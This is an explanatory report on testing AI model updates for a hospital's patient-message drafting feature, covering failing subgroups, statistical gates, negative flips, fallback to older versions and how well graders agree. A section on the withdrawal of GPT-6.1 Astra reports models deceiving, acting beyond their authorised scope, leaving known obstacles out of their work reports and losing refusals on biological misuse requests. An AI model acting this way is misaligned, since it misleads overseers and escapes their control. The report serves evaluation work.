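The best way to slice test cases also depends on the purpose. *CASPER* looks for groups of related cases that a system either mostly passes or mostly fails, so that testers can run a few cases and infer the results for the rest. This saves money when a team tests many small changes. For a release gate, the hospital should define its emergency slice by the danger to the patient, even if the results within it are mixed.

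### Finding slices with an algorithm

Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of cases with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on their X-rays:

1. They took every test image with the condition and recorded the list of numbers by which the model represented it just before giving its answer. Images that the model treats as similar have similar numbers.
2. They divided the images into two groups with a method called k-means. It places two centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. They did the same with three, four and five groups.
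3. For each of these four divisions, they ignored groups of 100 images or fewer and picked the pair with the largest difference in error rates.
4. From the four pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart, for a person to inspect.

The method worked well on images of collapsed lungs. Only 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a reviewer would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate the subgroups that the researchers already knew about. The hospital couldn't use these settings on its 80 emergencies, because they require groups of more than 100 cases.

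*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training encourages a model to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, so its internal numbers may not contain the detail that explains its errors. *FailureScope* (2026) instead groups tasks by which models fail on them. On 1,253 hard tasks and 18 models, this organised the failures better than grouping tasks by their text. The clusters were clearer than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the results, but they still overlapped considerably, with a separation score of about 0.14 out of a maximum of 1.

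A person can guide the search for failing subgroups, or slices, as it runs. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chose which errors to show an annotator, who confirmed whether they belonged to the same slice. On several slices of a toxic-comment test, the best versions performed competitively with only 2% to 10% of the available slice labels.

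Many of the slices that algorithms find are not real. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object. Some groups came from two discovery algorithms, PlaneSpot and the one in *Domino* (2022), and others were random samples of errors. The students described the kind of photo they thought caused the failures, and the researchers then tested the model on more photos of that kind.

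Of the 136 descriptions the researchers could check, 51% were correct, meaning the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on photos that matched the description. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino was clearly better than random. Groups whose photos had an obvious common theme were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. The three students who saw each group all agreed on what it showed only a quarter of the time. Clinicians reading patients' messages might do better than students looking at photos, but the hospital shouldn't assume so.

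The algorithms produce false leads partly because they tend to select cases with errors. A group of failed messages from worried parents doesn't show that the feature handles parents' messages badly, because the algorithm may have left out dozens that the feature handled well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore separates finding a possible slice from testing it, which requires all the relevant cases, not just those the algorithm selected. The hospital could collect a fresh set of parents' messages and measure the pass rate on those before adding the slice to its gate.

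### False alarms and missed harm

Each new slice contains fewer cases than the whole test, so its pass rate is less certain. The candidate's 97% on routine messages has a margin of error of less than one point, but its 75% on emergencies could be from about 65% to 85%. If only eight emergencies came from Polish speakers and six passed, the 95% interval would run from 35% to 97%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Either choice can leave the groups with the least data unprotected.

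Testing more slices also makes a false alarm more likely, just as adding conditions to a gate does. If the hospital tests 20 slices where performance has not changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 slices, a drop in any one slice triggers an alarm only if its p-value, the probability of seeing a drop at least this large by chance, is at most 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when slices overlap. Singh and colleagues applied this correction to 24 comparisons between voices, and 23 remained significant.

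The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms to find more real problems. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the next with 0.75%, and so on. It flags every slice up to the last one that meets its limit. If three slices had p-values of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.7% and all the others were above 10%, Bonferroni would flag one slice and Benjamini–Hochberg would flag three. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this method to limit the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that it works in large samples for pass-or-fail results, even if the groups overlap.

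Both corrections help decide which slices to investigate, but they can make a release gate less safe. If passes on emergencies fell from 74 to 66 out of 80, the p-value would be about 2.7%. An uncorrected test would flag the drop, while the Bonferroni correction would let the candidate through despite the eight additional bad drafts.

The trouble is that a gate of this kind releases a candidate unless it finds proof of harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare that rule with one that demands proof of safety. Let D be the measured change in a slice's pass rate, σ its standard error, δ the margin, and z the number that sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The two rules are

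release unless harm is proven: D + zσ ≥ −δ in every slice

release only if safety is proven: D − zσ ≥ −δ in every slice

A small, noisy test increases the standard error σ, which makes the rule based on harm easier to pass and the rule based on safety harder to pass. Suppose true performance in a slice falls by 20 points, the margin is five points and the standard error is ten. A gate that blocks a release only on proof of harm would release the candidate 56% of the time, while a gate that requires proof of safety would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

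Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that was slightly over the margin in one of 32 slices, with 512 cases in each. The gate that blocked release only on proof of harm, using a Bonferroni correction, released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while the gate that required proof of safety released it in 2.6%. The second gate needs no correction for the number of slices, for the same reason that separate limits on critical failures need none.

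This protection also causes some good candidates to be rejected. In the same simulation, a candidate slightly better than the baseline in every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With four times as many cases per slice, it nearly always passed. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested them on 35 to 37 examples of each digit. Their gate rejected every proposed update, including some that were more accurate on average.

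The hospital would also have too few emergencies for a reliable comparison. With 80 emergencies and a five-point margin, a candidate that exactly matched the baseline's 92.5% would still fail, because the uncertainty is about seven points. An unchanged candidate would need about 340 emergencies to pass four times out of five, though comparing the two versions message by message could reduce that number. The hospital can keep using the baseline until it has enough cases.

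### Pooling and oversampling

Pooling uses results from other slices to steady the estimate for a small one. A common formula is

pooled rate = γ × the slice's own rate + (1 − γ) × the rate predicted from other slices

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true pass rates across slices, and d is the variance due to the limited number of cases in this slice. A small slice has a large d, so γ is low and its estimate moves towards those of the other slices.

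Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the scores of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using only about 27 graded answers per type, and compared the estimates with the known results on the full set. The typical error was 8.2 points without pooling data across task types and 5.9 with their best method. Pooling alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from extra information, such as how often earlier models had answered each question correctly.

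Pooling could be dangerous in the hospital's gate. The candidate's measured pass rate on emergencies is 75%, and the other slices suggest a rate of about 96%. If the hospital assumes that true rates usually differ between slices by about three points, γ is 0.28 and the pooled estimate for emergencies is 90%. If it assumes about ten points, the estimate is 79%. The assumption matters most for slices that are both small and unusual, which are the kind the gate needs to catch, so the hospital should judge emergencies on their own results. Pooling is better for studying a long list of minor slices, and *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* reports reliable results from a related method for groups of fewer than 25 cases.

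Oversampling is a safer way to get a precise result for a critical slice. The hospital could test 1,000 routine messages, 500 about medication and 500 emergencies instead of sampling them in proportion to real use. The margin of error on a 75% pass rate for emergencies would shrink from 9.5 points to 3.8, while the margin for routine messages would grow only from 0.8 to 1.1. To calculate the overall rate, the hospital would still weight the slices by their shares of real use, which are 90%, 6% and 4%. The main drawback is the delay, because at 20 emergencies a week the hospital would need 21 weeks to collect the 420 more it needs.

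The hospital has to select the extra emergencies at random. If it took them from complaints, it would collect mostly failures, and a bigger sample wouldn't correct that. Kawano and colleagues showed this with user ratings of chatbot answers. They sampled answers that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other answers. The bias remained as the sample grew, while the intervals around the wrong estimate narrowed, which made them more misleading.

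### Whether the worst slice should decide

A worst-slice rule passes a candidate only if its lowest slice score meets the threshold, so it protects small groups as well as large ones.

But the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. If 20 slices of 80 messages each all have a true pass rate of 92.5%, the lowest measured rate will average about 87%. A gate that required at least 90% in every slice would block this feature about 96% of the time, even though it works equally well for every group.

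Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six common measures of the differences between groups. The more groups they divided 5,000 simulated cases into, the more every measure exaggerated the differences. They also tested a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. The usual method showed significant differences by race and age in how often the model correctly identified high earners. After they corrected for the small size of some groups, they could no longer rule out that there was no difference.

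That doesn't prove the groups were treated equally, and the hospital shouldn't release a candidate just because a small slice gives an unclear result. As with critical failures, it can apply the threshold to the confidence limit (here the lower one) instead of the measured rate, so that a good candidate is more likely to pass with a larger test. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise argues for fairness measures that encourage developers to gather more data about small groups.

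The rule should also set a minimum for each slice instead of limiting the gap between slices, because a developer can close a gap by making the better results worse. When Singh and colleagues told models to ignore how patients described their symptoms, the gap between the patients' and clinician's versions shrank by 14%, almost entirely because scores on the clinician's version fell. Having the models first rewrite the patient's account in clinical language halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points.

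Subgroups can have different error limits. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports on a health assistant that had to meet three limits set in advance. It could underestimate the urgency of at most 5% of urgent cases and 15% of non-urgent ones, and overestimate the urgency of at most 30% of the cases where that was possible. In each group, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate had to be below the limit.

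The assistant chose the right level of care in about 84% of the 770 cases, and its rate of overestimates was well within the limit. But it underestimated the level of care needed in 28 of the 406 urgent cases (6.9%, with an interval from 4.6% to 9.8%), so it did not meet the limit for urgent cases. To pass with that many cases, it could have made no more than about 11 such errors. It also did not meet the limit for non-urgent cases.

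## When a new version breaks what the old one got right

The hospital's candidate passed 60 of the 80 emergencies and the baseline passed 74, a net loss of 14. That difference doesn't show how many drafts got worse. The candidate might have broken 14 drafts and repaired none, or broken 20 and repaired all six that the baseline got wrong. To find out, the hospital has to compare the two versions message by message. Suppose it gets these results:

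| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 58 | 16 |
| Baseline fails | 2 | 4 |

A negative flip is a case that the baseline got right and the candidate got wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The candidate has 16 negative flips and two positive ones.

### Two ways to calculate the negative flip rate

The 16 negative flips are 20% of all 80 emergencies and 21.6% of the 74 that the baseline got right. The 20% rate fits with the ordinary scores because subtracting it from the positive flip rate gives the change in the pass rate (2.5% − 20% = −17.5 points). The 21.6% rate is the chance that the update breaks a draft that used to be fine, which matters more to clinicians who have come to rely on the feature.

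These two figures are close because the baseline is usually right, but they can be far apart when the baseline is weaker. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared the open model Qwen2.5 with its successor Qwen3 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong, which is 29.3% of Qwen2.5's correct answers and 12.2% of all the questions. A gate with a 20% limit would block the update under the first definition and release it under the second, so the rule has to state which one it uses.

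Qwen3 got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, but it still scored 2.1 points higher overall, so it must have corrected about 428 of Qwen2.5's wrong answers. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In a maths problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen2.5 correctly worked from 33 classes a week. Qwen3's answer fits a total of 13, which is the result of counting only one weekday plus Saturday.

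Sheng and Lu tested five updates of this kind on six benchmarks. The average score rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 contained negative flips, which affected between 2.6% and 55.2% of the previously correct answers. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025, so the rates may differ for today's leading models. Some of the flips were due to chance. On GPQA, a test of very hard science questions with four options each, the models scored not far above the 25% that guessing would earn. If both versions had guessed every answer, three-quarters of the old version's correct answers would have flipped.

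### McNemar's test

Sixteen flips against two looks like a real decline. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a lopsided result. It ignores the 62 emergencies on which the versions agree, because they don't favour either one. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 18 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of getting at most two positive flips out of 18 is

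(1 + 18 + 153) / 2¹⁸ = 172 / 262,144 = 0.00066

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get zero, one and two positive flips. The two-sided p-value is twice the answer, or about 0.0013, because it also counts equally lopsided results in the candidate's favour.

If the hospital tested each version on a different set of 80 emergencies, one set might happen to be harder, and the comparison would have to allow for that. When both versions answer the same messages, the difficulty cancels out and only the flips contribute uncertainty. For b negative flips and c positive flips among n cases, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is

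√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 16 and two flips, this is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 5.7 if the hospital treated the two sets of results as unrelated. The benefit is larger when the versions agree more often. Under the rule that requires proof of safety, with a five-point margin, an unchanged candidate needed about 340 emergencies to pass four times out of five. It needs only about 125 if 5% of the messages flip, half in each direction.

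Pairing can also make a decline look less certain. Suppose passes fell from 74 to 66. Comparing the totals gives a p-value of 2.7%. The one-sided McNemar test gives 0.4% if the drop consists of eight negative flips and no positive ones, but 5.8% if it consists of 14 negative flips and six positive ones, because so many flips in both directions suggest that the results are noisy.

McNemar's test is of little use when there are very few flips. Five negative flips and no positive ones give a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so no result with five flips or fewer can reach the usual 5% level. If those five drafts all missed heart attacks, the hospital shouldn't wait for statistical significance before blocking the candidate. With a very large test set, even a drop too small to matter can be statistically significant, so the gate still needs a margin.

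### Real regressions and random variation

A flip can occur even if the update didn't change how the feature handles that message. If a feature gets a message right 75% of the time, two runs of the same version have a 19% chance of producing a negative flip (0.75 × 0.25), and the same chance of producing a positive one. The hospital can measure this noise by running the baseline against itself. If every emergency had a 92.5% chance of passing on each run, the comparison would show, on average, five or six negative flips and as many positive ones, but it would show none if the same six messages always failed.

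McNemar's test allows for this noise across the whole slice, because chance flips should go in both directions equally often. But it can't identify which of the 16 messages the candidate really handles worse. If a test set contains only the baseline's past successes, some of them were lucky. Even an identical version would fail a few of those cases, and the failures would look like regressions.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a solution from clinical psychology. Psychologists use the Reliable Change Index (RCI) to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the measurement error of the questionnaire. Cacioli applied it to exam questions instead of patients, and gave each version of a model the same 2,000 questions ten times. Let p be the share of the ten answers to a question that were correct. Then

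RCI = (p for the new version − p for the old version) / S

S = √(E² for the old version + E² for the new version)

E = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of p across the questions. The reliability, r, measures how well the results from half of the runs match those from the other half, adjusted for using only half the runs each time. E is the typical error in p for one version, and S is the typical error in the difference between versions. A question has reliably improved if its RCI is above 1.96, and reliably worsened if it is below −1.96.

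For Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, S was 0.055, so a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to count as reliably changed. The average score rose by 2.8 points, but only 15.3% of the questions reliably improved, while 12.7% reliably worsened and 72.0% did neither. For most of the unchanged questions, both versions were always right or both were always wrong. Among the 652 questions that left room for change, 46.9% improved and 39.0% worsened. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, and someone using it for legal questions could not have learned this from the average.

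The study also compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, but it reports 426 reliably changed questions for that pair in some places and 591 in others. The Qwen results are therefore safer to use.

The RCI is probably too lenient for questions of middling difficulty, because S is an average that includes all the questions with no variation. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its score could easily change by two out of ten by chance, and only a change of about five out of ten would be convincing. This doesn't undermine the main result for Qwen, because the median change among its flagged questions was nine out of ten.

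Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance could produce. The 306 improvements were just above the resulting limit of 299, and the 254 declines were below it. But the declines could still be real. Swapping the labels turns an improvement into a decline, so this check seems to test mainly whether improvements outnumber declines, not whether either kind of change happened by chance.

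Many teams run each test case only once. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the RCI, using the smaller count of changes, with single runs at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that flipped in the single runs, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). If a model drops from ten correct answers out of ten to six, its most likely answer may still be the right one, and a single run would then show no difference.

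The hospital could rerun its 18 flipped emergencies ten times on each version, which takes 360 drafts. It should leave out the original results, because it used them to choose these messages. A fall from ten passes to five on one message would be fairly strong evidence of a regression. Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question, which is enough to compare versions across a whole benchmark but not to judge a single message. With three runs, even a fall from three passes to none has a p-value of 10%.

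Reruns shouldn't be used to excuse critical failures. If the candidate misses a heart attack in three drafts out of ten and the baseline misses it in none, chance could explain the difference between the versions, but a patient could still get one of the drafts that missed it.

### Preventing and predicting flips

The study of negative flips began in image recognition, where Yan and colleagues proposed a training method in 2020 to reduce them. Xie and colleagues extended this work to language processing in 2021. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues introduced MUSCLE, which trains an adapter (a small component added to a model) to keep the new version's answers compatible with the old one's. According to Cacioli, MUSCLE reduced negative flips by up to 40%. If the hospital's supplier matched that best result, about ten of the 16 negative flips would remain.

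Sheng and Lu looked for ways to predict flips while a model is in use, so that a risky case could go to a person or back to the old version. One possible signal is the new model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigns to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, or as the average log-probability of the words in a longer answer.

Another group of signals measures divergence between the versions. To calculate likelihood drift, both versions score the text that the new one wrote:

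drift = average over the words of ln(probability from the new version / probability from the old version)

If the new version gave each word a probability of 80% and the old version gave it 40%, the drift would be ln 2, or 0.69. A related measure compares the probabilities of the 50 most likely words at each step, not just the word the model generated. Flips would seem most likely where the versions diverge most.

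Sheng and Lu scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for questions that the old version got right. A measure of how much the two versions' answer probabilities diverged scored between 0.94 and 1.00. That near-perfect result is almost circular, because if the old answer was right, any different answer must be wrong.

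The results were more mixed for longer answers, where two different texts can both be correct. Confidence was usually enough for simple school maths. Likelihood drift improved the predictions for three of the five updates on a harder maths benchmark, and for most updates on code. Confidence is a poorer guide for code, perhaps because a program can look fluent and still fail when run. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

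The old version's confidence did not reliably predict which answers would later flip. It predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but its predictive score was between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The hospital therefore couldn't protect itself by checking only the messages on which the baseline had low confidence.

Live use is harder still, because nobody yet knows whether the old version's answer would have been right. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUC for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old version doesn't help. Likelihood drift fell less in some comparisons, from 0.80 to 0.76 in one of the programming tests, but it was close to chance in others.

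### Sending cases back to the old version

Sheng and Lu then tried a fallback that sent the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk to the old version. Choosing cases at random would catch about 10% of the negative flips. The table shows three updates, with the change in score relative to using the new version for every case.

| Update | Test | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using divergence | Change in score using divergence |
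|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School maths | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programs (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Both signals could catch far more flips than chance, but catching flips didn't reliably raise the score. Sending a case back to the old version may also lose an improvement. Only the Gemma update showed a clear gain, of about three programming tasks out of 164, with five flips repaired and two improvements lost. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing the results, so a team choosing one in advance should expect to do worse.

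The hospital has a simpler option because it knows which kind of message got worse. It could use the candidate for routine and medication messages and keep the baseline for emergencies. On the test set, that combination would pass 1,934 messages, compared with 1,920 for the candidate alone, and would fail six emergencies instead of 20. Unlike the signals in the study, this option doesn't require access to the models' word probabilities or internal activity.

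This arrangement depends on the software recognising emergencies before it drafts a reply. If it missed one in ten, eight of the 80 would go to the candidate, and the expected number of failures would rise from six to about 7.4. The real number could be higher, since an emergency that is hard to recognise is probably also hard to answer. The combined system is a new candidate and must pass the gate itself. It also works only as long as the supplier keeps the old model running, and it doesn't fix the six emergencies that the baseline already gets wrong.

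### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had become worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was due out in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

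Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's explanation. According to Ray, Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that Jain named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly.

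OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If OpenAI used the same test for GPT-6.1 Astra, every overstep by that model was a negative flip, because GPT-6 Astra had none. This would be true even if GPT-6.1 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

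OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for obeying restrictions and for honesty towards users, including one in which the model's search tool is broken. OpenAI's decision is similar to a conjunctive rule, since greater skill did not make up for less honesty. This is reasonable because people check less of the work when a model can do long tasks alone, so a false report is more likely to go unnoticed. It isn't clear, though, whether "the bar" was a number OpenAI fixed in advance or a judgement it made after seeing the results.

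OpenAI stopped this model before release, unlike the 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. But its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did not fully reverse the decline in honest reporting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

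OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one of the two areas that had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have decided that the other results made it acceptable. A gate with a written limit on how much honest reporting could decline would let readers tell these explanations apart.

OpenAI did correct some other regressions before the release. Mowshowitz reports that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, which partly solved the problem.

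Outside testers found another regression. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of how far the model could assist biological misuse, which included requests for help with evading screening. The full product has separate classifiers that can block such requests. With those switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them, whereas comparable versions of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the test.

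Every variant with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a comparison of the finished products would have shown no negative flips. But the model itself had lost a layer of protection that would have mattered if the classifiers failed. The hospital could miss a regression in the same way if it counted only the unsafe replies that clinicians let through, because careful clinicians would catch the unsafe drafts even if they became more common. It needs to compare the drafts as well as the replies that patients receive.

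## Human labels as the standard for grading

All the counts of failures and flips so far assume that the grades are right. Clinicians would need days to grade 2,000 drafts for every candidate, so the hospital would like a language model judge to do most of the grading. To measure the judge's errors, the hospital needs a calibration set of drafts that both people and the judge have graded. The human grades serve as the standard, and their reliability depends on what the hospital asks people to grade.

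### Facts, expert judgements and preferences

Researchers use the term "ground truth" for the answers they check a grader against. The term fits best when the question is factual. For example, if two nurses disagree about whether a draft gives the dose in the patient's chart, one of them has misread something, and anyone can settle the matter by comparing the draft with the chart.

For an expert judgement, such as whether a draft is safe to send to a patient with chest pain, ground truth means the conclusion that competent clinicians reach by an agreed procedure. Different clinicians or a different procedure might lead to another conclusion. Nobody can look up the correct answer, and even the patient's outcome wouldn't settle it, because a patient may recover despite bad advice.

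When a label records a preference, such as which of two drafts patients find warmer, the ground truth is what a particular group of people prefers. Someone who prefers the other draft isn't mistaken. Asking more patients gives a more precise estimate of how many prefer each draft, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

A single question often mixes all three. For example, "Is this a good reply?" covers whether the draft mentions an ambulance, whether the instruction is clear enough for a frightened patient, and whether the tone is kind. The hospital will get more consistent labels if it asks about each separately. Only the first two belong in a gate on critical failures.

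### Agreement when failures are rare

Suppose clinicians grade 1,000 drafts and reject 20, or 2%. One automatic grader passes every draft. Another rejects 15 of the 20 bad drafts but also 35 good ones.

| | Clinicians accept | Clinicians reject |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-everything grader accepts | 980 | 20 |
| Pass-everything grader rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Selective grader accepts | 945 | 5 |
| Selective grader rejects | 35 | 15 |

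Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. It is 98% for the grader that passes everything and 96% for the selective one, so the first scores higher even though it is useless.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its overall pass rate but chose which drafts to pass at random. The clinicians pass 98% of drafts and the first grader passes 100%, so Pₑ is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0, or 0.98. That equals the raw agreement, so kappa is zero. For the selective grader, Pₑ is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.932, and kappa is 0.41.

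The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) treats the two sets of verdicts as zeros and ones and calculates their correlation, from −1 to 1. With a failures caught, b good drafts rejected, c failures missed and d good drafts passed, it is

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

The selective grader has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.46. The pass-everything grader has no score because it rejects nothing, which makes the formula divide by zero. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the MCC because it is high only when a grader does well in all four cells of the table. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that kappa and the MCC match when the table is symmetric, but that in some unbalanced tables kappa gives the worse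 grader the higher score.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half of the drafts were bad and the selective grader made errors at the same rates, its kappa would rise from 0.41 to 0.71. When one label dominates, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases but have a kappa of −0.05. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning from court rulings, the scores on one measure matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

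Some researchers therefore drop kappa for lopsided data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is raw agreement, so the pass-everything grader gets 0.96 and the selective one gets 0.92. On AC1 they get 0.98 and 0.96, as they do on the B-statistic that Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer. These measures can show whether two competent people apply a label consistently, but the hospital can't use them to check whether a judge finds failures, because all three rank the useless pass-everything grader first.

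It is better to report both the detection rate, which is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. Papers that count a correct answer as the positive case call the detection rate specificity. The selective grader has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, while both rates are zero for the other grader. Neither rate changes merely because failures become rarer.

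*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. At Meta, two judges graded 1,000 outputs, of which 83 broke a safety policy. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge had higher raw agreement with the correct labels, 89.5% to 84.7%, although it missed 36 violations and the first missed 20. Its kappa, calculated from the same counts, was also higher, at 0.42 to 0.38. The first judge had higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of good outputs passed, at 81% to 75%.

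Balanced accuracy still gives the two rates equal weight. It would rank a judge with 80% detection and 10% false alarms just ahead of one with 95% detection and 26% false alarms. For missed heart attacks, the hospital might well prefer the second. The hospital should set a minimum detection rate and choose the judge that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

Some judges give a risk score instead of a verdict, and the hospital must choose the score at which a draft fails. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The studies of X-rays and negative flips used the area under this curve (AUC). A grader that gives every draft the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however rare failures are. A gate uses only one cut-off, but the AUC also covers cut-offs that the hospital would never use.

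Any measure is imprecise when there are few failures to study. Catching 15 of 20 bad drafts gives a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The hospital therefore needs to seek out more bad drafts for its calibration set. Adding them changes raw agreement and kappa, which is another reason to rely on the two separate rates.

### How far experts agree with one another

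*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from OpenAI's medical benchmark, in which 186 physicians judged whether a reply met a particular criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had two graders. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so random verdicts at that rate would have split about 35% of pairs. This roughly implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

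Replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information made a larger difference. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. They split on 13.4% when the only uncertainty was a gap in medical knowledge, so they mostly agreed on how a reply should handle an open medical question. The hospital may be able to reduce disagreement by giving graders the relevant part of the chart, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the remaining variation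 may come from individual doctors grading inconsistently. The data can't show this because no physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies confirmed their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

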